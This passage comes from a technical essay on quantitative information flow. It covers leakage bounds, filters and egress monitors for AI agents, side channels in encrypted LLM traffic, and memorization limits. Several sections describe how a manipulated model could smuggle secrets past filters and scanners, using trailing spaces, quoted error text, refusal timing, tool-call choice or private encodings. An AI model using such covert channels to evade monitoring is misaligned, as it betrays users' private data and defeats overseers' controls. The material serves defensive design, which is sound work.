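One of the fast methods he discusses, by Meng and Smith, works out how each pair of output bits is related and counts the outputs that these relations allow. Suppose the only outputs are 000, 011, 101 and 110. Any two of the three bits can take all four combinations, so the method counts eight outputs instead of four. The error can be much larger for longer outputs. A program can compute 31 output bits from 5 secret bits so that every pair takes all four combinations, and the method would then report a leak of 31 bits when the program can leak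 only 5.

Better engineering can help only to a limited extent, because the problem itself is hard. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2011) compares it with checking noninterference. Two runs with the same public input but different secrets and different outputs are enough to refute noninterference. Refuting a limit of N outputs takes N + 1 runs, so no fixed number of runs is enough for every limit. For Shannon entropy with equally likely secrets, no fixed number is enough even for a single fixed limit, which is another practical reason to cap the number of outputs instead.

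They also proved that checking a leakage limit is PP-hard, even for programs with no loops and only true/false variables. PP is a class of problems that includes deciding whether more than half of all possible inputs satisfy a formula. Checking noninterference for the same programs only requires determining whether any counterexample exists, which computer scientists believe is easier.

Testing takes less work than exact analysis. *NIFuzz* (2025) describes a tool that estimates leakage by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. This can find leaks in programs that are too complicated for exact analysis. But tests can miss some of the possible outputs, so their count is either exact or too low, and a cap on leakage requires a count that is never too low.

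### Information flow as flow through pipes

McCamant and Ernst (2008), in *Quantitative information flow as network flow capacity*, used a different approach that works on much larger programs. They treat a run of a program as a network of pipes, where secret inputs enter at one end and public outputs leave at the other. Each value the program computes is a pipe whose capacity is the value's size in bits, so a 32-bit number has a capacity of 32 and the result of a yes/no comparison has a capacity of 1. The run can reveal no more than the maximum flow through the network, which equals the smallest total capacity of any set of pipes that separates the secrets from the outputs.

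A simpler method, *tainting*, marks every output bit that the secret may have influenced and counts the marks. In a small program that prints punctuation characters from a secret string, tainting marked 64 output bits, while the maximum flow was 9 bits. McCamant applied these techniques to six existing programs in his thesis, *Quantitative Information-Flow Tracking for Real Systems* (2008).

| Program | Lines of code | Secret | Bits found |
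| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KBattleship, a game | 6,600 | positions of a player's ships | 1 for a miss, 2 for a hit that sinks nothing |
| eVACS, a voting terminal | 9,300 | voter's barcode | at most 403 |
| OpenSSH client, for remote login | 65,000 | private key | 128 |
| ImageMagick, for editing pictures | 290,000 | a picture of 375,120 bits | 1,464 if pixelated, 1,720 if blurred, 375,120 if twisted |
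| OpenGroupware.org, an office system | 550,000 | times of appointments | 12 |
| X server, which draws windows on the screen | 440,000 | displayed text | up to 21 for "Hello, world!" |

In the office system, which does much the same job as the calendar assistant, one user proposes a one-hour meeting between 9:00 and 18:00, and the program shows which of the 18 half-hours the other user has free. Each half-hour is a square in one of two colours, so there are 2¹⁸ possible grids and the count bound is 18 bits. For a user with a single appointment from 10:00 to 12:00, the tool found a point earlier in the program where less information could pass through, and reported 12 bits. Even this bound is loose, because if the observer knew that the user had at most one appointment in the period, only 172 grids would be possible, or 7.4 bits.

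Some of the other results are much looser. The 403-bit result for the voting terminal is too high, because the terminal's barcode holds only 128 bits of data and a 4-bit checksum. McCamant used only tainting for this program, and tainting counts the barcode again each time the terminal sends it. For the twisted picture, the tool found no bottleneck and reported the full size of the original. That figure is roughly right, since untwisting the picture recovers something close to the original. The tool measures the capacity of the channels that data flows through, so it can't distinguish a high-capacity channel that carries many different values from one that carries only a few.

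The 12 bits for the office system also apply only to the run that McCamant measured, and figures for single runs are not automatically upper bounds on leakage. Suppose a program prints a secret number n of characters, from 0 to 255. One way to measure the flow counts 8 bits for every run. Another counts n + 1 bits, one for each time the program checks whether to continue. Either method is valid if applied to all runs, but choosing the smaller figure separately for each run understates the flow. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−bits) over all possible messages cannot exceed 1 for an unambiguous code, but here it is 503/256, or almost 2. McCamant's tool avoids this by combining the networks from several runs and measuring them all at the same place. Untested runs may still reveal more, and the measurements leave out timing and the use of other resources.

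The tool was still useful for finding mistakes. KBattleship's reply to a shot included a number that revealed the length of any ship hit, when the opponent should have learned only whether the shot hit. McCamant noticed this while reading the code and could then use the tool to confirm that the repaired version revealed only 1 or 2 bits per shot.

### Putting a filter after a language model

These methods give no useful answer for a language model. The program that runs the model is ordinary code, but nothing in it restricts what the model can write. At each step the model scores every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and the program picks one. Private mail in the prompt can influence all the scores, so a flow measurement would find no bottleneck narrower than the reply itself. A 500-token reply drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can carry about 8,300 bits.

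Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, deals with this by splitting an agent into two parts, its scripts and its model. The scripts come from *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts that a user adds to the agent. Metere applies program analysis to the scripts, but treats the model as an adversary that may write anything, and puts a deterministic filter between the model and the outside world. Each skill comes with a list of permitted capabilities, such as reading files or contacting outside servers. For each tool call the model requests, the filter looks up the capability it requires and returns that capability's name if it is on the list, or "deny" if it isn't.

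With D capabilities on the list, the filter has D + 1 possible results, so each request can carry at most log₂(D + 1) bits through it, whatever the model or prompt. For ten capabilities, that is about 3.5 bits.

Metere presents this figure as the most that a manipulated model can leak per request, but it only covers the names of the capabilities. A permitted request also has contents, which his filter lets through. If the agent may contact outside servers, a web address of 100 characters from a 64-symbol alphabet adds 600 bits. Metere does acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover ordinary messages to the user, and leaves them to a separate scanner for sensitive data.

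The same idea can restore the count for the calendar form if the filter covers everything the observer sees. The filter has to check that each field contains a permitted value, discard the rest of the model's reply, write a new form with the fields in a fixed order, and send it after a fixed delay. There are then 175,201 possible results, including "deny", so the count bound is still 17.4 bits. The count depends on a short deterministic program, which the methods for ordinary programs can check.

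### What encrypted conversations reveal

A reason for the fixed delay is that timing and packet sizes reveal a good deal about conversations with commercial language models, as McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, found. These services usually send a reply piece by piece while the model is still writing it. Someone who can watch the encrypted traffic, such as an internet provider, sees the size of each piece and when it arrives.

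McDonald and Bar Or picked one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and used a language model to produce 100 versions of a question about it. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the sizes and timing of the encrypted pieces. They left a fifth of the versions out of training and used them to test whether the classifiers could recognise new wordings.

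Each classifier's score was the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100% when the classifier ranks every conversation on the topic above all other conversations. The score was above 98% for 17 of the 28 models. It was lower for Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%), possibly because those services send several tokens at once.

The researchers also projected the results to more realistic traffic, with 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic. For 17 models, an eavesdropper could pick out 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. This projection extrapolates somewhat beyond the data, since the experiment had fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions per model.

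Recognising one topic is a yes/no question, so the classifiers extracted at most one bit per conversation. The count bound for the same traffic is far higher. If the service sends every token separately and an eavesdropper can distinguish 16 lengths, a reply of 100 tokens can carry 400 bits through the lengths alone. *NetEcho* (2025) explains that when a packet contains several tokens, only their combined length is visible. Sending the whole reply at once, padded to one of four standard sizes, would limit the information in the lengths to 2 bits, but the user would have to wait for the complete reply.

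McDonald and Bar Or tested three milder remedies: adding random padding, grouping tokens together and inserting extra packets. Each made eavesdropping harder, but none gave complete protection. Random padding obscures the lengths without reducing the number of distinct lengths. Several providers have introduced countermeasures since the researchers alerted them, so the measured rates may no longer apply to those services.

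Besides leaks through packets, *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks, describes leaks through the time a model takes to reply and through *caches*, where a service stores work it may be able to reuse. A prompt that begins the same way as a stored one gets a faster answer, which can reveal something about another user's prompt. For an observer who uses the same service, the list of visible features should therefore include how quickly the service answers the observer's own later requests.

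Some services also show the model's reasoning or its raw token scores. In experiments on seven models, *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) found that showing attackers either one increased leakage by about 0.5 bits per query. That figure is Shannon leakage measured under particular attacks. A worst-case model could encode far more information in a page of visible reasoning, so a count has to include the full length of the reasoning.

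### Signs of a wrong count

A field with no maximum length can take infinitely many values, even if its content looks harmless. If the assistant can end its reply with any number of blank spaces up to a million, the number of spaces can carry almost 20 bits. Setting a maximum length makes the number of possible values finite, but removing the spaces is the only way to stop them from carrying information.

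Error messages are easy to forget because they are not part of the normal reply. A list of 20 fixed error codes is harmless, since it adds only 20 possible results to the form's 175,200. But many programs quote the text that caused the error to help with debugging. A worst-case assistant could then deliberately enter 40 characters of its choice as an invalid date, and the error message would leak all 240 bits.

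Retries cause a similar problem. If the filter rejects a form and asks the model for another, the delay may show how many attempts the model needed. With a maximum of five attempts, this adds up to 2.3 bits even if nobody outside sees the rejected forms. A fixed delay removes these bits only if it is long enough for all five attempts.

Refusals and silence both count as outputs. One standard refusal adds a single possible result to the form. But language models tend to explain their refusals, and if the explanation reaches the observer as an ordinary message, the model has an unlimited text field again. An assistant can also leak information by choosing when to refuse. If it declines only on days when the user has a medical appointment, the standard refusal reveals the appointment.

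The choice of which tool to call is probably the hardest of these to notice, because each call can be reasonable. With ten capabilities and a "deny", Metere counts 11⁸, or about 214 million, possible sequences of eight requests, to show that a computer can check them all. An observer who saw the whole sequence could receive up to 27.7 bits from it, not counting anything inside the requests. If the assistant can decide whether to consult an outside map service before it replies, the owner of that service can learn one bit about the calendar just from whether a request arrives.

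## Adding up leakage over repeated outputs

An agent usually answers more than once. If it gives t answers about the same secret and each answer can take N values, there are Nᵗ possible sequences of answers, so the count bound for the whole sequence is t × log₂ N bits. Ten replies of "free" or "busy" can leak at most 10 bits in total, and a million replies can leak at most a million bits.

The rule holds even if the observer chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Any plan for doing this is a tree in which every answer leads to a next question. If each question has N possible answers and the observer asks t questions, the tree has at most Nᵗ endpoints. The questions add nothing to the count, because the plan and the earlier answers determine them. Choosing questions at random doesn't help the observer either because, as Mestel points out, the observer could make all the random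 choices beforehand, which amounts to picking one fixed plan.

The guessing proof also applies to repeated outputs. A blind guesser can follow the observer's plan and invent each answer at random. All t invented answers match the true ones with probability 1/Nᵗ. The proof holds even if the system remembers earlier questions and changes its behaviour, as agents do.

### Why measured leakage does not simply add up

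Leakage measures that depend on the prior odds do not follow this rule. The cancer test that Alvim and colleagues describe has a min-entropy leakage of zero when one person in 125 has the disease. But if a second test makes its errors independently of the first, two positive results raise the chance of cancer to about 57%. The best guess then changes to "cancer", so the two tests together have a min-entropy leakage above zero.

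The capacities of repeated runs on one secret add up to a valid limit on their combined leakage if, once the secret is fixed, the outcome of one run has no influence on the outcome of another. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, make this assumption and treat the runs as separate systems that receive the same input. No secret can then make a pair of outputs more probable than the product of each output's highest probability under any secret, so the capacity of the pair is at most the sum of the capacities. For two cancer tests, that sum is 1.74 bits, while the exact figure is 0.89.

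An assistant with memory can violate the condition. Suppose it puts a random bit in its first message. In its second message, it repeats the bit if the slot is taken and sends the opposite if the slot is empty. Each message alone looks like a coin toss and has a capacity of zero, but the two together reveal whether the slot is taken. The count bound of 2 bits still holds, so for an agent it is safer to add count bounds than capacities.

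Repeated questions also make noise less effective. If a program randomly flips a "free" or "busy" answer one time in four, someone who asks nine times and takes the majority answer is right about 95% of the time. The program should therefore decide at random only once whether to flip the answer, then store the result and give it to everyone who asks.

### Twenty guesses and twenty comparisons

The sum of the per-answer bounds can greatly overestimate the total leakage, even when every answer could carry a full bit. Suppose the secret is one of 1,048,576 equally likely numbers, and the observer may ask twenty yes/no questions.

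If the observer may only ask "Is it x?", as with a password, at most one guess can get a "yes". Twenty guesses therefore have 21 possible sequences of answers, since the "yes" can come on any one of them or not at all. If the observer may ask "Is it below x?", each answer can halve the range, and after twenty questions only one number is left.

| Twenty questions | Possible sequences of answers | Bits |
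| --- | --- | --- |
| "Is it x?" | 21 | 4.4 |
| "Is it below x?", all chosen in advance | 21 | 4.4 |
| "Is it below x?", each chosen after the last answer | 1,048,576 | 20 |

The middle row is low because twenty thresholds fixed in advance cut the range into only 21 intervals. Boreale and Pampaloni proved in *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* that, if a system keeps no memory between questions, observers who plan their questions in advance can eventually learn as much as those who adapt. Making observers submit their questions as a batch would therefore only delay the leakage. They would need more questions, but at most by a factor equal to the number of different questions available. Here they would need all 1,048,575 thresholds to learn what an adaptive observer learns from twenty.

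So a batch rule works only with a limit on the number of questions, and it also depends on which questions the system accepts. An observer who could ask for individual binary digits of the number would get all 20 bits from a batch of twenty. Similarly, each question to the calendar assistant can concern a different half-hour, so eighteen questions can reveal the whole 18-bit pattern of a working day. In that case, adding one bit per answer gives the exact leakage.

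Mestel proved that deterministic systems with a finite number of internal states show the same split. Leakage grows either logarithmically or linearly with the length of a run, never at a rate in between. He interprets logarithmic growth as safe and linear growth as dangerous, and gives an efficient algorithm for determining which applies.

For example, an assistant that sends a standard acknowledgement a million times, but may replace at most one of them with "please call", has 1,000,001 possible histories, or 19.9 bits. If it may replace up to three, the bound is 57.2 bits, and if it may replace any number of them, the bound is a million bits. Even the logarithmic cases are not safe for every secret, because 19.9 bits is enough to convey a six-digit code. A language model has far too many internal states for Mestel's algorithm, but a filter that allows only three exceptions has just four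 states.

### When only the tally matters

Attacks on encryption commonly use thousands of observations of one secret. A server that decrypts messages with a private key takes slightly longer for some keys and messages than for others. In a textbook version of RSA encryption, each 1 in the key requires an extra multiplication, so the running time reveals how many ones the key contains.

*Blinding* disguises each message with a random number before decryption and removes the disguise afterwards, so the observer cannot tell which number the server was working on. *Bucketing* delays each answer until the next of a few fixed times. Köpf and Dürmuth showed that with both, leakage grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries. Köpf and Smith tightened the bound and stated it in min-entropy in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* (2010).

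With blinding, every running time is a fresh draw from one distribution, which depends only on the key. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its members, and a product doesn't depend on order. "Fast, fast, slow" is therefore exactly as likely as "slow, fast, fast", whatever the key. The order reveals nothing, and only the tally of each running time matters. Dantas, Gay and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Bucketing in Systems with Non-Deterministic Timing Behavior*, give the resulting bound for n queries and O distinguishable times:

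leakage ≤ log₂ C(n + O − 1, n),

where C(n + O − 1, n) is the number of ways to divide n identical items among O boxes. For three times it equals (n + 2)(n + 1)/2. A million queries give these bounds:

| Distinguishable times | Adding bits per answer | Counting tallies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1,000,000 bits | 19.9 bits |
| 3 | 1,584,963 bits | 38.9 bits |
| 10 | 3,321,928 bits | 160.9 bits |

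Dantas and colleagues consider a 512-bit key and a program with 512 different running times. The leakage bound reaches the full 512 bits after 153 measurements. With three buckets, the bound is only 14 bits after the same number of measurements, and it takes about 1.6 × 10⁷⁷ measurements to reach 512 bits.

The tally bound is still too high, because the tally is random. Suppose a key makes half of all answers slow. In a million queries the observer will count about 500,000 slow answers, give or take 500, and cannot distinguish this key from one with almost the same rate. For two running times, the capacity formula for randomized systems gives 10.3 bits instead of 19.9. Dantas and colleagues mention a later bound that is about the square root of the earlier ones. This fits the calculation, because taking the square root of a count halves the number of bits.

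But real machines do not release answers at exact moments. When Dantas and colleagues built bucketing for Java programs, each answer came out somewhere within an interval after its intended time. This increases the number of distinguishable times, which raises the bound. If each of three buckets spreads over 100 distinguishable moments, the tally bound for a million queries rises from 38.9 bits to about 3,900. In their measurements, bucketing still cut the estimated capacity of the timing channel by 84% when they built it into the application and by 78% when they built it into the operating system.

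The tally argument also depends on the running times being independent draws. A program written to leak could choose the order of its fast and slow answers and send one bit with each. A language model that remembers the conversation may not produce independent draws either. The smaller leakage bound still applies if a separate program collects the model's million yes/no answers and publishes only the number of yeses. That number has 1,000,001 possible values, so it leaks at most about 19.9 bits however the model behaves.

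### Predicting when answers will be ready

*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) proposes a way to limit timing leaks without requiring blinding or an honest program. A *mitigator* stands between the program and the observer and delays outputs so that their timing contains only a limited amount of information. The designer can choose any limit, but lower limits make the system slower.

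In a simple version, the mitigator predicts that every answer will be ready 0.1 seconds after the question, and sends each answer at that moment. If an answer isn't ready, the mitigator doubles the delay and keeps the longer delay for all later questions. The timing reveals something only when a prediction fails. Suppose questions come one at a time and every answer is ready within 102.4 seconds. The delay can then double at most ten times, and a list of the answers at which it doubled describes the timing completely. For a million answers there are about 2^177.5 such lists, so the timing leaks at most 178 bits. If the observer could instead distinguish 100 response times for every answer, the bounds for the individual answers would add up to 6.6 million bits.

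However, a few slow answers early on can slow down every later answer. After ten doublings, even the easiest question takes 102.4 seconds. A mitigator could return to shorter delays, but if the timing of each return depends on how fast the program is running, each return is another event that the observer can see.

In *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, Zhang, Askarov and Myers extended the method to systems that answer requests. They report a leak of at most 850 bits over 100,000 requests, with about 30% more delay. That is less than a hundredth of a bit per request, but 850 bits could still contain six 128-bit keys. A designer protecting one key would need a much lower limit and have to accept more delay.

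Wei, Harris and colleagues later found that the method protects general-purpose programs insufficiently and unevenly. They measured the share of secret inputs that still have the worst leakage after mitigation, and nobody can predict which inputs those will be. A cap has a related problem, since limiting total leakage doesn't determine whose information leaks.

### Total caps and rate limits

The bounds so far limit total leakage, but security standards have often limited the rate instead. The US Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, called a covert channel of more than 100 bits per second "high", because many older computer terminals ran at about that speed. It treated channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It also recommended that systems be able to record the use of channels faster than one bit in ten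 seconds. Even the slowest of these rates would quickly leak a secret as small as an encryption key.

| Rate | Bits per day | 128-bit keys per day | Time for one key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 bits per second | 8,640,000 | 67,500 | 1.3 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | 86,400 | 675 | 2 minutes 8 seconds |
| 1 bit in ten seconds | 8,640 | 67.5 | 21 minutes 20 seconds |

A rate limit can protect a secret that soon loses its value, such as a login code that expires after thirty seconds. It can also protect a secret so large that copying it takes impractically long, which is why limits on outgoing traffic can protect model weights. A medical diagnosis fits into a few bits and stays sensitive for life, so a rate limit doesn't protect it in either way.

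Metere (2026) proposed a ledger of this kind for AI agents in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*. Each destination an agent can write to has a "bucket" of bits, which refills at a set rate. A scanner estimates how much hidden data a message could contain, and the monitor deducts this amount from the bucket. For example, a string of n characters in base64, a common encoding for binary data, counts as up to 6n bits. When the bucket is empty, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

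Because the bucket refills, the ledger limits the rate of leakage. A bucket of 20 bits that regains one bit an hour allows 8,780 bits to leak in a year, enough for 68 keys of 128 bits each. Metere also relies on the ledger for leaks that his filters can only reduce. His image filter rounds the average brightness of each picture to one of eight levels, which leaves 3 bits per picture, so 43 pictures could carry one such key.

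In his tests, the monitor stopped every text encoding when all its stages were switched on. In its default setting, it detected messages hidden in word choice, spacing, punctuation and base64 but let them through in full. These results cover only known encodings, and the scanner's estimate is not a bound based on counting possible outputs. An agent that shares a private code with an outsider can hide bits in ordinary sentences without the scanner counting them as leakage.

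Undercounting leakage matters even in small systems. Suppose the calendar assistant has a cap of 10 bits, and its designer counts one bit for each "busy" but nothing for "free", because an empty slot seems harmless. The assistant stops answering after ten "busy" replies. Over twenty questions it can produce 616,666 different histories, so it can leak up to 19.2 bits, almost twice the cap. Counting one bit for every reply, including "free", limits the total to 10 bits.

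### When the allowance runs out

Once the total cap is reached, nothing the observer sees may depend on the secret. The calendar assistant could answer every later question with "please ask the user directly", after the same fixed delay. It must not make exceptions for urgent requests if it judges urgency by reading the calendar. The switch to this standard reply can also leak information. If every reply counts as one bit towards a ten-bit cap, the switch leaks nothing, because an observer can predict that the eleventh question will get the standard reply. If the number of bits counted depends on a reply's content, the timing of the switch can reveal something about that content, so the total must include that leakage.

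The allowance resets only when the secret is replaced, because the observer keeps the old answers from one day or conversation to the next. Ten leaked bits of an old encryption key reveal nothing about a new, randomly chosen one, so the new key can start with a full allowance. A calendar is harder to treat this way because only some of next month's appointments are new. A weekly hospital visit, for example, is the same secret as before.

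A single leakage limit must cover all observers who might cooperate. If an assistant may reveal 10 bits to each correspondent, thirteen correspondents can together receive 130 bits, enough for a 128-bit key, without any of them exceeding the limit. One person with thirteen email addresses can do the same. In Metere's design each destination has its own bucket, so an attacker who controls a hundred permitted destinations can use a hundred buckets. Since an assistant usually cannot tell which outsiders know each other, the safe choice is a single limit for all of them. Every system that can read the secret must share that limit as well, whether bits are counted when the system writes or, as in some designs, when it reads.

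An outsider can use up a shared 10-bit allowance by asking ten pointless yes-or-no questions, and the user's colleagues then get no answers. Publishing one answer for everybody avoids some of this. A free/busy grid for the 18 half-hours of a working day leaks at most 18 bits however many people read it, because they all see the same thing. If the assistant instead tailors the grid to each reader, a hundred readers could together receive up to 1,800 bits about the user's calendar and anything else the assistant can read.

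## Working out how many bits the task needs

The count bound limits how much information an output could carry. To set a cap, a designer also has to know the task's *required bits*, the least information about the protected data that the output must carry for the task to succeed. If the cap is lower than that, the agent will fail at some of its work. The required bits depend on what the reader of the output has to find out, and very little on the output's length.

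### Tasks that need zero bits

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe a task by the user's request, the tools the agent may use, and the possible states of the data those tools can reach. The state of the data can affect which sequences of actions solve the task. A task is *data-independent* if a single sequence, including the final reply, solves it in every possible state, and *data-dependent* otherwise.

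The task "Send my manager the standard holiday notice" is data-independent. The agent can do it without reading anything, so it needs zero bits. "Check my last three emails and create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting" is data-dependent, because the right action depends on what the emails say. Costa and colleagues point out that the agent's planner ideally needs only one bit for this task, to tell it whether there is a request. They classify 5% of the office tasks and 44% of the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a test suite for agents, as data-dependent.

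Using this definition to measure leakage requires care when the agent forwards data. Costa and colleagues classify "send my top three emails to a colleague" as data-independent because the agent can refer to the emails by a variable name without reading them. If the observer is the colleague, who does read them, the sequence of actions has to include the text of the emails. The sequence then differs from mailbox to mailbox, and the task needs as many bits as the emails contain. If the observer sees only which tools the agent uses, the task needs zero bits.

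### The smallest set of actions that covers every case

Costa and colleagues use their definition to sort tasks into two classes. It also leads to an exact number of required bits, although they do not take that step. Write out each sequence of actions as the observer sees it. Then look for the smallest set of sequences that contains, for every possible state of the data, at least one sequence that solves the task. If that set has K members, the lowest cap that allows perfect success is

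required bits = log₂ K.

Let K be the size of the smallest set of outputs that includes a solution for every state. A system that always picks a suitable member of this set has only K possible outputs, so a cap of log₂ K bits is enough. Under a lower cap, the system would have fewer than K possible outputs, and in some state none of them would solve the task. For data-independent tasks, K is 1 and the task needs zero bits.

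Suppose an outsider asks the calendar assistant for any free half-hour between 9:00 and 18:00, and the user never has more than three of the 18 half-hours booked. The designer can choose four half-hours in advance, such as 9:00, 11:00, 14:00 and 16:00, and have the assistant offer the first one that is free. At least one of them must be free, so the answer is always one of four times and reveals at most 2 bits. Three half-hours would not be enough because the user could be busy in all of them. A complete free/busy grid could reveal almost 10 bits, because 988 different calendars have at most three bookings.

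A trusted program can reveal even less by picking at random from all the free half-hours. At least 15 are free, so on any calendar, each half-hour is picked with a probability of at most 1/15. The formula for randomized systems adds these maxima over all 18 half-hours, which gives 18/15, or 1.2, so the capacity is log₂ 1.2, about 0.26 bits. An outsider who is offered 11:00 learns only that 11:00 is free, which was likely anyway. No method has a lower capacity, because any given half-hour is free in only 15/18 of the calendars with three bookings.

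| Most half-hours the user can have booked | Half-hours to choose in advance | Required bits | Capacity with a trusted random choice | Complete grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.08 bits | 4.2 bits |
| 3 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.26 bits | 9.9 bits |
| 9 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.0 bits | 17.2 bits |
| 17 | 18 | 4.2 | 4.2 bits | 18.0 bits |

In the random method, a program outside the language model has to make the choice, because a model that can name any of the 18 half-hours can send up to 4.2 bits. Even a worst-case model can send at most 2 bits if it has to choose from a list of four.

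For larger tasks, finding the smallest set is a hard computational problem, but approximating it takes little computation. A simple method starts with the sequence that solves the task in the most states, then adds the one that solves it in the most remaining states, and so on. With a million possible states, the resulting set is at most about 15 times the size of the smallest one, which adds no more than 3.9 bits.

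If no sequence solves the task for more than one of a group of m states, the task needs at least log₂ m bits, and any cap below that is too low. For example, there are 18 calendars with exactly one free half-hour, and each requires a different offer, so an assistant that must handle all of them needs at least 4.2 bits. But this bound can be lower than the real requirement. If the user has at most three bookings, any two calendars share a free half-hour, so the bound is 0 bits, although a list of offers chosen in advance needs 2 bits.

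Freedom of wording doesn't add to the bits a task needs, because the set of allowed outputs needs only one acceptable wording for each case. If a ten-page report recommends one of eight suppliers, and only the recommendation has to depend on their confidential bids, the task needs 3 bits. If the report must also state the winning price to the nearest dollar, and that price could be anything from $1 to $1,000,000, the task needs up to 23 bits.

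### Accepting some errors

Few tasks require perfect success. Suppose each half-hour in the calendar is booked with probability 20%, independently of the others. An assistant that always offers 9:00 reveals nothing and is right 80% of the time. With one bit it can choose between two half-hours, and at least one of them is free 96% of the time. With two bits it can choose among four, and the success rate rises to 99.84%. These figures are points on a curve that shows the best possible usefulness for each number of bits.

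*Rate-distortion theory*, which Claude Shannon founded, studies such curves. It defines the rate R(D) as the smallest mutual information between the data and the output among all systems whose average error is at most D. For a long list of independent yes/no records, each equally likely to be yes or no, the rate per record is

R(D) = 1 − h(D), where h(D) = D log₂(1/D) + (1 − D) log₂(1/(1 − D)).

Here D is the share of records the output may get wrong, up to one half, and h(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. If D is 10%, h(D) is 0.469. A report on 1,000 such records with 10% errors therefore needs about 531 bits.

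The lower limit follows from how much uncertainty the report must remove. Without the report, there are 1,000 bits of uncertainty about the records. Someone who has the report is unsure only whether it is wrong about each record, and that uncertainty is at most 0.469 bits per record on average. At most 469 bits remain in total, so the report must supply at least 531.

The obvious way to use the permitted errors is to report 800 records correctly and write "no" for the other 200, about half of which would be wrong. This takes 800 bits, far more than necessary. A better system uses a codebook, a collection of reports that the designer chooses in advance so that every possible set of records differs from at least one report in no more than 100 places. The system then sends the number of a report that is close enough to the actual records.

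This is the smallest-set problem again. Each report is within 100 errors of about 2^464.6 of the 2^1000 possible sets of records, so the codebook needs at least 2^535.4 reports, or 535.4 bits. The step-by-step method above needs at most about 2^544 reports, or 544 bits. Both figures are slightly higher than the formula's 531 bits because these codebooks guarantee at most 100 errors every time, while the formula only limits the average.

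| Errors allowed | Bits for 1,000 records | Bits if the system reports some records exactly and guesses the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 919 | 980 |
| 5% | 714 | 900 |
| 10% | 531 | 800 |
| 20% | 278 | 600 |
| 40% | 29 | 200 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

Raising accuracy from the 50% expected of coin tosses to 60% takes only 29 bits, while raising it from 90% to 100% takes 469. Tasks that require exact copying therefore suffer most under a low cap.

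A designer could also produce 10% errors by flipping each answer at random with probability 0.1. The Shannon leakage would again be 531 bits, but the capacity would be 1,000 × log₂ 1.8, or 848 bits, so an observer's chance of guessing all the records could rise much more than you would expect from the Shannon figure. The codebook limits leakage to 544 bits by either measure.

The task needs fewer bits if people already know something about the records. If only 20% of them are "yes", a report with 10% errors needs 1,000 × (h(0.2) − h(0.1)), or 253 bits. If 10% or fewer are "yes", writing "no" for every record keeps errors within 10% and reveals nothing. The number of bits also depends on what the reader wants to know. Reporting the exact number of yeses among 1,000 records takes only 10 bits.

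### Answering questions that come later

Suppose a reader will ask about only one of the 1,000 records, but the system has to write its report before it knows which one. By the same proof, the report still needs at least 531 bits to give the right answer 90% of the time, whichever record the reader picks. If the reader asks first, one bit is enough for a correct answer. An assistant that writes a handover note for a colleague may therefore need a far higher cap than one that waits for the colleague's questions.

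Machine learning has the same difficulty, because a training algorithm must produce a model before anyone knows which cases the model will face. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) constructed tasks in which every sufficiently accurate model must encode large amounts of irrelevant training data. In these tasks the trained model is the output and the training examples are the secret.

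In one task, the data come from many groups, each with its own random string of d bits. Each training example contains a group's name and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point, with some of the bits flipped at random. The model is later given another noisy beginning from one of the groups and has to predict the next bit. If there are as many groups as examples, about 37% of the groups appear exactly once in the training data. For such a group, the algorithm has only one noisy copy and can't tell which bits are wrong. Since the model may have to predict any of them, it has to keep them all, including the errors.

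Brown and colleagues measured what the model reveals to someone who already knows every group's true string, so that only the peculiarities of the training examples count. For n examples and N groups, this is at least

m × (d + 1)/2 × [h(f) − h(2ε / (q(1 − 2f)²))] − n log₂ N bits,

where m is the expected number of groups with a single example, f is the chance of a flipped bit, q is the chance that a test case comes from a group with a single example, and ε is the amount by which the model's error rate exceeds the lowest possible.

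With 1,000 groups, 1,000 examples, strings of 100,000 bits and a 10% chance of flipping each bit, the training examples contain about 50 million bits. A model with the lowest possible error rate must encode at least 8.6 million bits about these examples that even someone who knew all the true strings could not have predicted. But this bound falls to about 0.9 million bits if the error rate is one percentage point above the minimum, and to zero at just under 1.2 points.

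The theorem proves only that the model contains the information, not that anyone can extract it efficiently. For a second task, in which models had to assign data points to clusters, Brown and colleagues trained simple models on synthetic data and attacked them using only queries. On average, they recovered over 97% of the bits in examples that were the only ones from their cluster.

These results depend on the algorithm not knowing the true strings. If it did, it could ignore the examples and reveal nothing about them. The proofs also assume that the groups are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for natural language or images. They expect weaker versions of the result to hold without this assumption, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant details and the algorithm can't tell which are which.

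More training data reduces the need to memorize. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) calculated how quickly this need falls, using the fact that a new case shares only a little information with the training examples. If at most a fraction ρ of what the model retains about the examples can help with a new case, the model must retain about 1/ρ bits to make a prediction that needs about one bit of help. With more examples from the same cluster, the shared pattern stands out from the noise and ρ rises, so the model can retain less.

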